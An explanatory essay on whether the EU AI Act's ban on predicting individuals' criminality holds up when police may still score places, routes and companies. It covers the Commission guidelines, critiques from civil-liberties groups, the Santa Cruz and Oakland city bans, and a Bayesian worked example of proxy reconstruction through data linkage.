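# Do bans on predicting individuals work when places, routes and companies may still be scored?

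## What does a ban on predicting people, but not places, routes or companies, forbid?

Crime prediction, which police and journalists often call predictive policing, uses statistics or artificial intelligence to estimate where crime will happen or who will commit it. A typical system searches past police records, sometimes along with social and economic data, for patterns that came before earlier offences, and turns those patterns into risk scores. One system might rank people by how likely they are to offend, and another might rank a city's streets by the chance of a burglary in the coming week. Customs officers use scores for shipping routes, and tax inspectors use them for companies. A prediction's *unit of analysis* is the kind of thing it is about, such as a person, street, route or company.

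Some laws forbid predictions about people but permit predictions about other units, such as places, routes or companies. Such a rule is a *unit-defined prohibition*. The clearest case is Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. People live at addresses, drive along routes and own companies, so a score for one of those things may also carry information about a person. A *proxy* is a permitted piece of information that stands in for a forbidden one because the two are statistically linked. *Proxy reconstruction* means using permitted predictions about other units to recover a forbidden judgement about a person. How often that happens is a question of fact, but answering it requires knowing exactly what the law forbids. Article 5(1)(d) forbids much less than the phrase "ban on predictive policing" suggests.

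### The text and its three conditions

The article bans AI systems that assess or predict "the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence" when the assessment rests "solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on that person's "personality traits and characteristics". A natural person is a human being, as distinct from a legal person such as a company or a charity. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

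The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide this sentence into three conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission wrote them for the national authorities that enforce it.

The ban applies only if someone places the system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it, so a vendor and a police force can each break the rule separately. The system must also assess or predict the risk that a human being will commit a criminal offence. The Commission reads this requirement as forward-looking, covering offences that have not happened yet and attempts or preparations now under way. It applies at any stage, from crime prevention through detention hearings to release from prison.

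The remaining condition, the basis of the assessment, causes most of the difficulty. The AI Act takes its definition of *profiling* from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law: "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data to evaluate "certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as behaviour, reliability, location or movements. Profiling therefore requires automation, personal data and an evaluation of a person. A burglary forecast for a street is automated and may use records containing victims' addresses, but it isn't profiling because it evaluates nobody. Group profiles are a less clear case. Analysts can build a description of the typical burglar from old cases without profiling anyone, but on the Commission's reading, profiling begins when a system applies that description to a specific individual. The number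 of people the system assesses at once makes no difference.

Personality traits and characteristics overlap heavily with profiling, but including them in the article also covers assessments that fall outside the formal definition of profiling. Recital 42, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of the Act, gives nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car as examples. Because place of residence is included, a street's burglary rate cannot be the sole basis for predicting that a resident will offend, although calculating that rate for the street is lawful.

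The Commission tries to rule out a careless reading of "solely" that would let a police force escape the ban by adding one more variable. It requires anything added to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and it regards facts already established about a crime as the best candidate. In its view, the ban covers a system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, car type and marital status. The ban normally also covers a tax authority's tool that picks out possible tax criminals by dual nationality, birthplace and number of children. The Commission takes the same view of a police tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or a friend has a high rating.

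However, a system seems to fall outside the ban if the people it scores have been convicted of an offence or detained on suspicion of one. In examples on its AI Act information platform, the European Commission treats reoffending scores for prisoners and detained young suspects as lawful, reasoning that verifiable facts already connect these people to a crime.

The exclusion at the end of the article applies only if a human assessment, based on facts about a crime, comes first and the system then supports it. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. Officers may then use a system that combines place-based predictions with number-plate records of the suspects' cars. The exclusion does not apply if the software identifies the suspects in the first place. The Future of Privacy Forum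 notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that neither the Act nor the guidelines directly define "objective and verifiable" facts. With only examples to go on, a police force has some room to argue about which facts qualify.

The ban can apply outside the police, for example to a bank that must by law screen its customers for money laundering. The European Commission expects, though, that a bank that follows the anti-money-laundering rules will not breach the ban. The ban does not cover a company that scores customers to protect its own money, even if the scoring incidentally assesses the risk of crime. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

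### What the guidelines leave outside the ban

Paragraph 212 of the guidelines deals with *place-based prediction*, which forecasts where and when crime is likely without naming who will commit it. The Commission writes that such policing does not, in principle, involve "an assessment of a specific individual", so the ban does not cover it. The main example is a system that scores the areas of a city for burglary or knife crime, using past crime rates and street maps, so that commanders can decide where to send patrols. The paragraph also covers customs tools that predict where drugs or illicit goods are, and microphones that locate gunshots in real time, although this is detection more than prediction. In principle, the exclusion no longer applies if a system then uses a place's score to profile a person.

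Paragraph 215 treats companies, associations and other legal entities similarly. A tax or customs authority may run a model on a company's transactions and declarations to estimate the risk that it will commit fraud, even when the fraud would be a crime. The Commission qualifies this with the word "typically", because a sole trader is both a business and an individual.

Both readings have support in the Act itself. Under Recital 42, the ban does not cover risk analysis that isn't based on profiling individuals or on their traits. The recital's two examples are using suspicious transactions to estimate the likelihood of financial fraud by businesses, and predicting where customs officers will find narcotics or illicit goods, for instance from known trafficking routes. A recital cannot override an article, but unlike Commission guidance, it is part of the law that Parliament and the member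 states passed. Predictions about routes and companies therefore have stronger legal support than predictions about neighbourhoods. Crime maps of a city are not among the recital's examples, so the case for allowing them rests on its general wording and on paragraph 212.

Paragraph 217 describes a different gap, in which authorities can score individuals directly, without a proxy, because the ban covers only criminal offences. A public authority may use AI to predict that a named individual will commit a petty traffic offence, or will be responsible for irregularities in tax or procurement. The Commission's reason is that prosecuting administrative offences intrudes less on people's rights. The permission holds even if the checks that follow turn up signs of a crime. A government cannot escape the ban just by relabelling a crime as an administrative offence, since "criminal offence" has its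 own meaning in EU law and the Court of Justice looks at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

### How the negotiations ended

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, settled its contents in closed negotiations that ended in December 2023. Fair Trials, a criminal-justice campaign group, had called since 2021 for a ban on predictive and profiling systems in policing, alongside European Digital Rights and more than fifty other organisations. Its *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems* describes the result, which fell short of the ban they wanted.

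Fair Trials describes the final ban as significantly weaker than the version Parliament had voted for that June. The deal prohibited some predictions about individuals but left out geographic systems, which the group says police forces across Europe use widely and which it blames for reinforcing racism in policing. It adds that member states pushed hard to remove or weaken many of the prohibitions. Fair Trials wrote this before the agreed text was published, and a campaign group's view of a closed negotiation cannot establish what concessions each side traded. It was right about the outcome, since the published article covers individuals but not places.

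### Outside the lighter duties as well

A system that is not banned might still be subject to obligations. The AI Act allows *high-risk* systems under certain conditions. They must perform accurately, someone must assess and reduce the risks they pose to fundamental rights, and trained staff must oversee them and have the power to stop using them. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its point 6 covers law enforcement, including tools that assess a person's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling, and tools that profile people during criminal investigations.

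Paragraph 355 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) puts "the analysis or mapping of locations or geographic areas" outside the points of Annex III that deal with risk assessment and profiling by police. The Future of Privacy Forum had earlier concluded that a system which fails to meet all the conditions for the ban will land in the high-risk tier. That is broadly right for police tools that score people but wrong for tools that score places, at least on the Commission's reading.

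The draft gives the example of a police system that sets a terrorism threat level for a district of government buildings, using intelligence reports, recent incidents and political developments. The Commission sees no profiling there, because the level applies collectively to everyone present and singles out nobody. This fits a little awkwardly with the draft's preceding paragraph, where the Commission explains that applying a group profile to individuals is profiling, since it directly affects them and influences their personal situation. A raised threat level can affect the people in a district too. The test is evidently whether the system evaluates someone in particular, not just whether it affects people.

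The European Commission seems to intend the exemption to cover crime maps even when the underlying reports contain personal data. Its platform examples exempt forecasts of burglary risk in a neighbourhood as long as nobody links the prediction to identifiable individuals, and criminality scores for neighbourhoods as long as the system does not profile anyone. The draft might still narrow the exemption, because its example of a system outside the high-risk tier, a tool for predicting risk areas at concerts and sports events, relies solely on the density of people or on "geographical and non-personal data". A burglary report that includes the victim's address is arguably personal data, so a strict reader could say that many real crime maps fail this test.

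Put together, the two sets of guidelines sort typical systems like this:

| Unit of analysis | Example | Under the Article 5(1)(d) ban? | High-risk under point 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Terrorism risk from age, nationality, address, car type and marital status | Yes | Does not arise |
| Person | Reoffending score for a detained young suspect | No | Yes |
| Person | Risk of petty traffic offences | No | No |
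| Place | Burglary forecast for a neighbourhood | No | No |
| Route | Anomalies in shipping routes and declared cargo | No | No |
| Company | Fraud risk from transactions and tax declarations | No | No |

Other laws may still apply to the systems in the lower rows. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive applies when police process personal data, and it forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if the profiling results in discrimination. Neither the ban nor the directive covers a forecast that involves no personal data.

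The European Commission published the high-risk guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and no adopted version had appeared by early December. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The wording on places could change, but removing the exemption would be surprising because it follows directly from Annex III's references to natural persons.

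### What changed in 2026

Lawmakers amended Article 5 in 2026 but left point (d) unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

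A provider breaks the new bans by selling a system intended to produce the forbidden output. It also breaks them by selling a system without adequate safeguards if that output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Point (d) has no matching clause for a permitted prediction that foreseeably leads to a forbidden one.

The dates also matter when looking for effects. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) has the original prohibitions applying from 2 February 2025 and the two new ones from 2 December 2026. The 2026 regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. From that day, certain users of high-risk systems must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before deploying a system (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Until then, the AI Act imposes no high-risk duties on a police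 force that uses either a reoffending score or a burglary map.

### Three meanings of targeting

People who ask whether such a ban prevents targeting may mean any of three results, and a rule can prevent one without preventing another.

A police force might list by name the residents it considers most likely to commit burglary, in ranked order. Article 5(1)(d) forbids such a list if the ranking is based solely on profiling or personal traits, but allows it if facts about actual offences substantially affect the ranking.

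A score can also change how a person is treated even when there is no list. Suppose a commander sends extra patrols to a street with a high burglary forecast, and an officer there stops a resident who would have gone unnoticed two streets away. The ban does not apply, even if the resident feels targeted, because the police used the system to assess only the street.

Someone may also identify a person from data that carried no name, for example by working out from phone locations who travels every morning between a certain house and a certain office. Article 5(1)(d) does not cover identification alone, because it applies only to a system that assesses somebody's risk of committing an offence. Privacy law may help, because data that point to one identifiable person can count as personal data even without a name.

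## Why draw the line at the person, and who thinks it is the wrong line?

Article 5(1)(d) lets police score a street but bars them from scoring its residents on profiling alone. Parliament and the Council give the moral reason in Recital 42. They start from the presumption of innocence and hold that people should be judged on "their actual behaviour". Someone whom a computer ranks as a likely burglar hasn't committed the predicted burglary, so they can't clear their name with an alibi.

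A police force that forecasts burglaries on a street does not accuse anyone. Most residents are potential victims, and the burglar may live across town. If the forecast is wrong, the police waste some patrol time, whereas a wrong forecast about a person can lead to surveillance, a search of their home or a longer stay in prison.

### The usefulness of scoring places

There is also a practical reason, which is that crime clusters by place. In *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place* (2015), the criminologist David Weisburd measured this clustering by street segment, meaning both sides of a street from one intersection to the next. In the five larger cities he studied, including New York, Seattle and Tel Aviv, half of all recorded crime happened on 4 to 6% of segments, and a quarter on about 1 to 2%. In three smaller cities, half happened on 2 to 4%. Where he had data for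 many years, these shares held fairly steady even when total crime rose or fell a lot. Weisburd's proposed "law of crime concentration" is that, for a given measure of crime and a given small unit of geography, the share of places that accounts for (say) half the crime stays within a narrow band.

Some of the apparent concentration of crime on a few streets arises simply because there are fewer crimes than street segments. If a town has 5,000 segments and 200 robberies a year, the robberies can occur on at most 4% of the segments, even if they are randomly distributed. This matters less for all crime in a large city, where incidents can far outnumber segments.

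A *hot spot* is a small area, often a street segment or a grid square, with much more crime than most. Police departments can typically patrol only 1 to 3% of a city effectively, according to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020), so their choice of areas matters a good deal.

Clustering alone can't justify the line, though. *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), a qualified defence of crime prediction by the American think tank R Street Institute, points out that crime also clusters among a small share of people. R Street regards careful place-based prediction as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which is supported by some of the strongest evidence in criminology. But if clustering were enough to justify prediction, it would justify lists of likely offenders too. A defender of the line has to show that scoring people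 does more harm than scoring places.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues built crime forecasts for the Pittsburgh police and tested them in a year-long trial in which patrols reduced serious violence. The last of their nine recommendations to other cities is "Predict where, not who". They have in mind tools like Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which estimated a person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim. They argue that such lists raise serious privacy concerns and that their errors affect identifiable people, some of whom have never committed a crime. They also argue that an officer who has read that a man is high-risk is more likely to prejudge him than one who knows only that the corner is high-risk, and may misjudge him or use force improperly as a result.

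They don't think choosing the right unit is enough. They think what officers do on arrival is perhaps the most critical factor, and they warn that frequent stops and arrests for minor offences can do substantial harm in a forecast area. So they support scoring places under certain conditions, none of which Article 5(1)(d) imposes.

### The ecological fallacy

Another argument for the line comes from the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members. The sociologist William S. Robinson gave the standard demonstration in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. Across individuals, the correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate was +0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. Across states, the correlation between the share of residents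 born abroad and the share who were illiterate was −0.53, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Someone with only the state figures could wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than people born in the country.

People can easily make the same mistake when reading crime maps. If two men from another district commit 40 burglaries in a year on a street with 300 residents, the street has a very high burglary rate even though none of its residents is a burglar.

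Robinson's result gives limited support to the view that a place score is poor evidence about a resident. He showed that group figures can mislead about individuals, not that they always do. For race and illiteracy, which he also examined, the state figures greatly exaggerated a real link among individuals (0.77 against 0.20). People also often make the mistake of judging individuals by group figures. An officer who regards everyone on a high-scoring street as a bit more suspicious is making it, and a rule about what software may predict doesn't stop him.

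### The case against the line

*Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, which European Digital Rights (EDRi) drafted with Fair Trials and five other groups during the campaign to amend the Act, calls for a ban on predictions about individuals, groups and locations alike. The groups argue that police records reflect decades of decisions about whom to watch and where, so any system that learns from them will send officers back to the same communities. They consider this pattern so ingrained that only a full ban would help.

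They also appeal to the presumption of innocence, the same principle that Recital 42 uses to justify a narrower rule. They say these systems profile individuals, groups and locations as criminal before anyone has done anything. That stretches the legal principle, because the presumption protects a person whom the state accuses, and a neighbourhood can't be guilty or innocent. The argument works only if police who treat a place as criminal will treat the people in it the same way.

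Ferris and Lyall (2025) offer evidence for that step in *New Technology, Old Injustice*, written for Statewatch, a civil liberties group in London. They drew on research by partner organisations in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain, which found at least nine hot-spot prediction systems.

Several of these systems used facts about residents directly in the place score. PredVol, which forecast car thefts for the French gendarmerie, used 600 social and demographic variables, including unemployment and school attendance. A related French system, PAVED, used nationality, immigration, household income and education. The gendarmerie has stopped using both. A patrol-planning tool of the Spanish National Police divided Madrid's residents by nationality and calculated a "police contact goal" for each group. Dutch police used a model that counted "non-Western" residents with at least one foreign-born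 parent. They later removed that variable but kept data on income and benefits, which Ferris and Lyall regard as proxies for race and class.

A place's risk score can track poverty even when it uses no data about residents. Risk terrain modelling rates places by physical features such as bars, bus stops, fast-food outlets and street lighting. Amnesty International UK investigated how London's Metropolitan Police used it. Ferris and Lyall report that Amnesty found that the areas where the model predicted serious violence corresponded closely to areas with more deprived Black, Bangladeshi and Pakistani residents, and concluded that its use reinforces racial profiling. Amnesty also found that 32 of the 46 UK forces it looked at used some form of place-based prediction. Serious violence may be more common in deprived areas, so the overlap between predicted violence and deprivation doesn't prove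 that the model is biased. Either way, the overlap indicates which residents will encounter the extra officers.

Berlin is the clearest example of how classifying a place can affect the people in it. The city's police classify some areas as *kriminalitätsbelastete Orte* (places affected by crime), using crime statistics and other information that they don't specify. In these areas, officers may check identities and carry out searches without concrete suspicion. The German constitution forbids checks based on race, but Lina Schmid, a legal expert whom Ferris and Lyall quote, argues that the classification lets police avoid this ban, because formally they are policing a place and anyone in it. A residents' group near Görlitzer Park reports that police check almost exclusively Black people and other minorities, including language students on their way to class.

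These are residents' accounts, without counts of stops, and the harm they describe comes from a legal power that would exist without forecasting software. Still, they show a weakness in the argument from police psychology, because an officer with no name to look for must still decide whom to stop. Matthias Monroy, who edits a German civil rights journal, guessed in a comment on a Bavarian burglary forecasting system that officers expecting a break-in would stop people in scruffy clothes or hoodies, or with a different skin colour. If he is right, taking the name out of the prediction gives the officer's own habits more influence over who is stopped.

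Place scores can also settle on the same places for years. Before their trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested several methods on Pittsburgh's past records, using each to pick the riskiest 1% of the city every week. With a simple average of past crime, about 70% of the picks were grid squares that stayed on the list every week of the three-year test. The list contained no names, but people living in those squares would have had extra police outside their homes for all three years. To counter this, they recommend sending some patrols to other places where crime has risen temporarily.

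They also advise against using arrest data, demographic data, poverty levels or neighbourhood proxies for any of these, which would rule out several of the systems that Ferris and Lyall condemn. PredVol and PAVED are therefore strong evidence against careless place scoring, but weaker evidence against a tool that uses only emergency calls and reports of crimes with victims.

Ferris and Lyall note that most of the systems police use in Europe rely on ordinary statistics and are not AI. The AI Act covers only AI systems, so adding places to Article 5(1)(d) might leave many police systems untouched.

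Ferris has become more pessimistic about the ban. When the negotiations ended, he was a policy officer at Fair Trials and called the partial ban "a small victory". In 2025 he and Lyall wrote that its final exclusion, for systems that support a human assessment, makes the ban effectively meaningless, because police can always describe their software that way. That claim goes too far, because the exclusion doesn't cover software that picks out the suspects in the first place.

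### Santa Cruz and Oakland

Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, says that community opposition in the United States has mostly concerned place-based prediction, which is also the kind police there use most. That may be why two Californian cities banned predictions about places as well as people.

Santa Cruz had been an early customer. From 2011 its police used a program that divided parts of the city into blocks 500 feet on a side and flagged those where crime was likely, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In June 2020 the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, the first in the country to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020).

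Santa Cruz's ban, in *Chapter 9.85* (2020) of the municipal code, covers software that predicts who is likely to commit a crime, what such people are like, whom crime will affect, or "the locations or frequency of crime". The definition includes trends "in the past or future", so on a literal reading it might cover an ordinary crime map. The council can still approve a tool by resolution if it finds that the tool meets standards of validated, peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias, which in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the software.

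Burbank (2021) reports in *Oakland becomes first in the nation to ban predictive policing biometric surveillance* that Oakland's council also voted unanimously and that its ban took effect on 12 January 2021. The headline is wrong about predictive policing, because Santa Cruz had banned it six months earlier. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) defines the technology as algorithms that use existing data to forecast "places or times that have a high risk of crime", or people and groups likely to be connected to a crime. The ordinance has no approval route like the one in Santa Cruz. It also forbids the city to use information obtained from such technology, so Oakland's police can't ask another force for its forecasts. If they receive a forecast by accident, they must generally destroy it and report the incident. The Sebastopol Municipal Code,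 from a smaller Californian city, likewise bans both predictive policing technology and information obtained from it.

The Oakland council's reason, given in the ordinance, was that arrest data can encode racist policing, which makes the tools more likely to predict crime in minority neighbourhoods or among minority people. Seventeen organisations had explained the mechanism a month earlier in a letter, EFF's *Community Support for the Privacy Advisory Commission’s Proposed Amendments* (2020). Police record more crime where they patrol more. An algorithm trained on those records sends them back to the same area, where they record more crime, and the area's score rises again. This *feedback loop* can affect an area just as easily as a person.

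The letter's other claim, that the technology "does not work", is weaker. The letter mainly cites a Los Angeles program, and the police department there could conclude almost nothing about whether it worked. That is a good reason not to buy the software, but it doesn't show that the software fails.

Oakland made one exception, for algorithms that only map past crime, such as heat maps. This exception permits more forecasting than it appears to. Fitzpatrick and colleagues compared ten forecasting methods and found that, for the small share of a city that police can patrol, the most accurate was the average number of crimes in each grid square over the previous twelve months. An Oakland commander can lawfully get much the same information from a map of last year's violent crime. The ban does seem to rule out the more complex model that the researchers used to forecast short-lived flare-ups,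 which they valued because it spread patrols over more of the city.

The ban also hasn't stopped Oakland's police from treating some districts differently because of their history. A police report in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes a network of gunshot-detecting microphones that covers about 32% of the city's land. The police chose areas with the most gunfire in past data. In 2025 the system sent them 4,605 alerts, and they treated each one as a call of the highest priority. The microphones don't predict anything, but the police judged places when they chose where to listen, and that choice affects where officers go.

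Neither city appears to have repealed its ban. The Santa Cruz chapter was still in the municipal code in October 2025, and Oakland's police were still filing reports under chapter 9.64 in March 2026.

### What the two sides dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no study will settle it. People can accept patrols concentrated in poor districts if they think the state wrongs someone only when it accuses them, but not if they think unequal policing is itself wrong. But the two sides also make factual claims that evidence could support or refute.

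The two sides disagree about whether police data measure crime or police activity. EDRi and its allies hold that every system trained on these data will reinforce discrimination. Fitzpatrick and colleagues accept the danger for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them, but think it is much smaller for robberies and shootings, which people tend to report whether or not an officer is nearby. If EDRi and its allies are right, forecasts built on reports of serious violence should also shift towards heavily patrolled areas, even where the violence hasn't changed.

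Sharma notes that some American campaigners have moved from arguing that crime-forecasting tools are biased to arguing that they are ineffective, and a few call them pseudoscience. Weisburd's figures make the strongest version of that claim hard to believe, because a police force can predict a fair amount of next year's crime just by assuming that it will happen where this year's did. It is less clear whether expensive software improves on that assumption, or whether the resulting patrols prevent crime.

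Defenders and critics of the line also disagree about what a street's score reveals about someone who lives there. Defenders think it reveals very little, while critics think it stands in for race and poverty. Both could be right, since a score might barely predict whether a resident will commit a crime and still predict the resident's income or ethnicity well.

Finally, they disagree about what officers do when sent to a forecast location. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe officers who walk around, talk to residents and rarely arrest anyone. Ferris and Lyall describe identity checks, searches and arrests. Both descriptions may be accurate for different police forces. If so, officers' orders could matter more to residents than whether the software scored a person or a place.

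## How much does a score for a place reveal about a person linked to it?

A police force can turn burglary scores for streets into a ranking of people, even though the scores contain no names. It uses a register, such as the electoral roll, to find out who lives on each high-scoring street, then sorts those people by their streets' scores. Joining two data sets through something they share, here an address, is called *linkage*. Similarly, a number plate can link a driver to a route, and a company registry can link a director to a firm.

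A clerk could do all this in a spreadsheet, without artificial intelligence. The AI Act might then not apply, because an officer who compares two lists by hand may not be using an AI system to profile anybody.

### One flag

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1,000 will commit an offence next year. Police software flags certain places where 5,000 people live, including 500 of the future offenders. A randomly chosen resident of the flagged places has a 10% chance of being a future offender, compared with 1% for the town as a whole. The flag is therefore informative about the people who live there, but 90% of them will not commit an offence that year.

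Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. It works with odds. Before anyone looks at the flag, the odds that a resident will offend are 1 to 99. Then:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of offenders flagged ÷ share of non-offenders flagged)

The flag covers half of the offenders and 1 in 22 of the non-offenders (4,500 of 99,000). Offenders are therefore 11 times as likely to be covered, so being covered raises a person's odds of being an offender from 1:99 to 11:99, a probability of 10%. Statisticians call this multiplier of 11 a *Bayes factor*.

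The rarer the thing being predicted, the larger the multiplier has to be. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a study of how lenders can detect proxies for race or sex, Nirek Sharma calculates the multiplier, or Bayes factor, needed to be 95% sure that someone belongs to a group. It is 19 if the group is half the population and about 614 if the group is 3%. For the town's offenders, who are 1% of the population, the same formula gives 1,881, but the place flag's factor is only 11.

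### Two more flags

Now suppose the police also flag some routes and some companies. They use number plates to find who regularly drives the flagged routes, and a registry to find who runs or works for the flagged companies. Like the place flag, each new flag covers half of the offenders and 1 in 22 of everyone else. Suppose too that the three flags are independent among offenders and among non-offenders, so that, for example, an offender with the place flag is no more likely than other offenders to have the route flag.

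Each flag then multiplies the odds of offending by 11. The place and route flags together raise the odds to 121 to 99, a probability of 55%. About 455 people have both flags, and 250 of them will offend. Adding the company flag raises the odds to 1,331 to 99, a probability of 93%. Only about 134 people have all three flags, and 125 of them will offend.

A missing flag is evidence too. Half of the offenders lack any given flag, against 21 in 22 of the non-offenders, so its absence roughly halves the odds. The police can therefore rank everyone in town by counting flags:

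| Number of flags | People | Future offenders among them | Share who will offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 134 | 125 | 93% |
| 2 | 961 | 375 | 39% |
| 1 | 12,676 | 375 | 3% |
| 0 | 86,229 | 125 | 0.1% |

The figure for people with exactly two flags is 39%. This is lower than the 55% based on place and route alone, because the police now also know that these people don't have the third flag.

This is proxy reconstruction at its most effective. Nobody scored a person, yet the police have a list of 134 people, nearly all of them offenders. The list is a poor tool for reducing crime because it leaves out 875 of the 1,000 offenders. But the people on it are still singled out, about nine of them wrongly.

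### Flags that overlap

That result depends mostly on the three flags being independent. They could instead cover exactly the same 5,000 people, perhaps because everyone in the flagged places drives the same flagged road to work at the same flagged warehouses. Joining the data sets would then still produce a list of 5,000 people, 10% of whom would offend.

In general, the second multiplier has to be calculated among people who already have the first flag. Suppose 300 of the 500 offenders in the flagged places also have the route flag, as do 1,800 of the 4,500 non-offenders there. The route flag then covers 60% of the offenders and 40% of the non-offenders, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and brings the probability that someone with both flags is an offender to about 14%.

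Real cases lie between full independence and full overlap, but a good deal of overlap is likely because people tend to drive on roads near their homes and many work nearby. If the police built all three scores from their own records, the same past patrols may also have raised all of them.

Overlap limits what the police can learn, but they can still overestimate what they have learned. An analyst who assumed independence and multiplied by 11 three times would report a 93% risk for each of the 5,000 people. The true figure would be 10%, so 4,500 of the people on the list would be innocent.

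### How many people share a score

A place score gives everyone in the place the same rank, so how much it reveals about one person depends on how many people are there. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) reports that police in Los Angeles, Atlanta and more than 50 other American cities were using PredPol, a program that draws 500-foot blocks like those in Santa Cruz. In a district with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, one block would hold about 230 people, who would all share its score. A score for a house with one occupant is effectively a score for that occupant.

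Scoring smaller places reveals more about their residents only if risk differs between those places. Suppose the town's flagged places are 50 streets, each with 100 residents, and ten residents of each street will offend. If those ten are scattered along the street, a finer map adds nothing. If they all live in one building of 20 people, a map that flags those buildings covers 1,000 residents, half of whom will offend. The probability that a resident of a flagged place will offend rises from 10% to 50%, even though the map uses no extra facts about any individual.

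A finer map gives more detail, but its scores can be less reliable because one burglar or one unlucky year can decide the score for a building of 20 people. Nirek Sharma describes the same trade-off in his test for proxies, where narrower groupings find smaller pockets of a group but produce more false alarms.

Statisticians can split the variation in who offends into variation between units and variation within them. If *p* is the offending rate in the whole town and *r* is the rate in a person's own unit, the total variation, *p*(1 − *p*), equals the variance of *r* across residents (between units) plus the average of *r*(1 − *r*) (within units). In the town with one place flag, the total is 0.0099 and the part between flagged and unflagged places is 0.0004, or about 4%. The other 96% is among people with the same flag status. With three independent flags, the share captured by the flags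 rises to about 27%.

Defenders of place scores could quote the 4% as proof that a score reveals almost nothing about a resident, and critics could reply that the same flag raises a resident's estimated risk tenfold. An average figure can be low even when one particular value is very revealing. Nirek Sharma demonstrated this on artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to a group and 1% had a certain flag. At the strongest setting, 92% of those with the flag belonged to the group, but the correlation between flag and group was just 0.19. Anyone who tested the flag by its correlation alone might well have approved it.

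### Crime scenes are often not offenders' homes

The invented town also makes place scores look more useful to the police than they usually are, because its offenders live in the flagged places. Most crime maps record where offences happened, so anyone who reads them as maps of where offenders live risks the ecological fallacy.

If future offenders are no more likely than anyone else to live in the flagged places, 50 of the 1,000 live there. The Bayes factor is then 1, and a resident's risk stays at 1%, however accurately the map predicts crime. If 150 of them live there, a resident's risk is 3%. About 15 people would have three independent flags of that strength, and only 22% of them would offend.

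So the 10% figure may be much too high for a typical burglary map. It could be more accurate for offences that people commit at or near home. A police force could check by comparing its old forecasts with the addresses of convicted offenders, though convictions cover only the offenders it caught.

### A real case: estimating race from an address

American regulators have long used area figures to estimate the race of named people so that they can catch discrimination. Car lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so an official checking whether a lender treats Black applicants worse has to estimate which applicants are Black. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains how.

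The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimates a loan applicant's race and ethnicity from their surname and address. In the census, 73% of people called Smith describe themselves as non-Hispanic White, so an applicant called Smith starts with a 73% probability of being in that group. Mapping software then places the address in a small census area, and Bayes' rule adjusts the probability according to who lives there. The result is a probability for each of six racial and ethnic groups. The loan file serves as the register, and the census table is the permitted information about a place. According to the CFPB, using surname and address together is more accurate than using either alone.

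The method ranks people well. *Trends in medical debt in the United States*, which used it on credit records, cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95. A concordance statistic is the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher probability of belonging to it than a random outsider. Guessing would score 0.5. By this measure, the town's place flag scores about 0.73 and its three independent flags score about 0.90.

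Place alone reveals much less about a person. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) looked at voters in Florida and North Carolina whose surnames were missing from the census table. Predictions of their race depended entirely on the census tract where they lived, and clustered in a narrow range.

The usual form of the method also assumes that name and address are independent once race is fixed. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) tested a closely related assumption on voter files from the same two states and found that it nearly held. Within a racial group, differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation in the paper's numerical representation of names, beyond what chance would produce. Even so, the paper's version of the method became less accurate for most groups as the assumption failed more badly. There is no reason to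 expect a similar assumption to hold as well for crime flags, which, unlike surnames, can depend on where police patrolled the year before.

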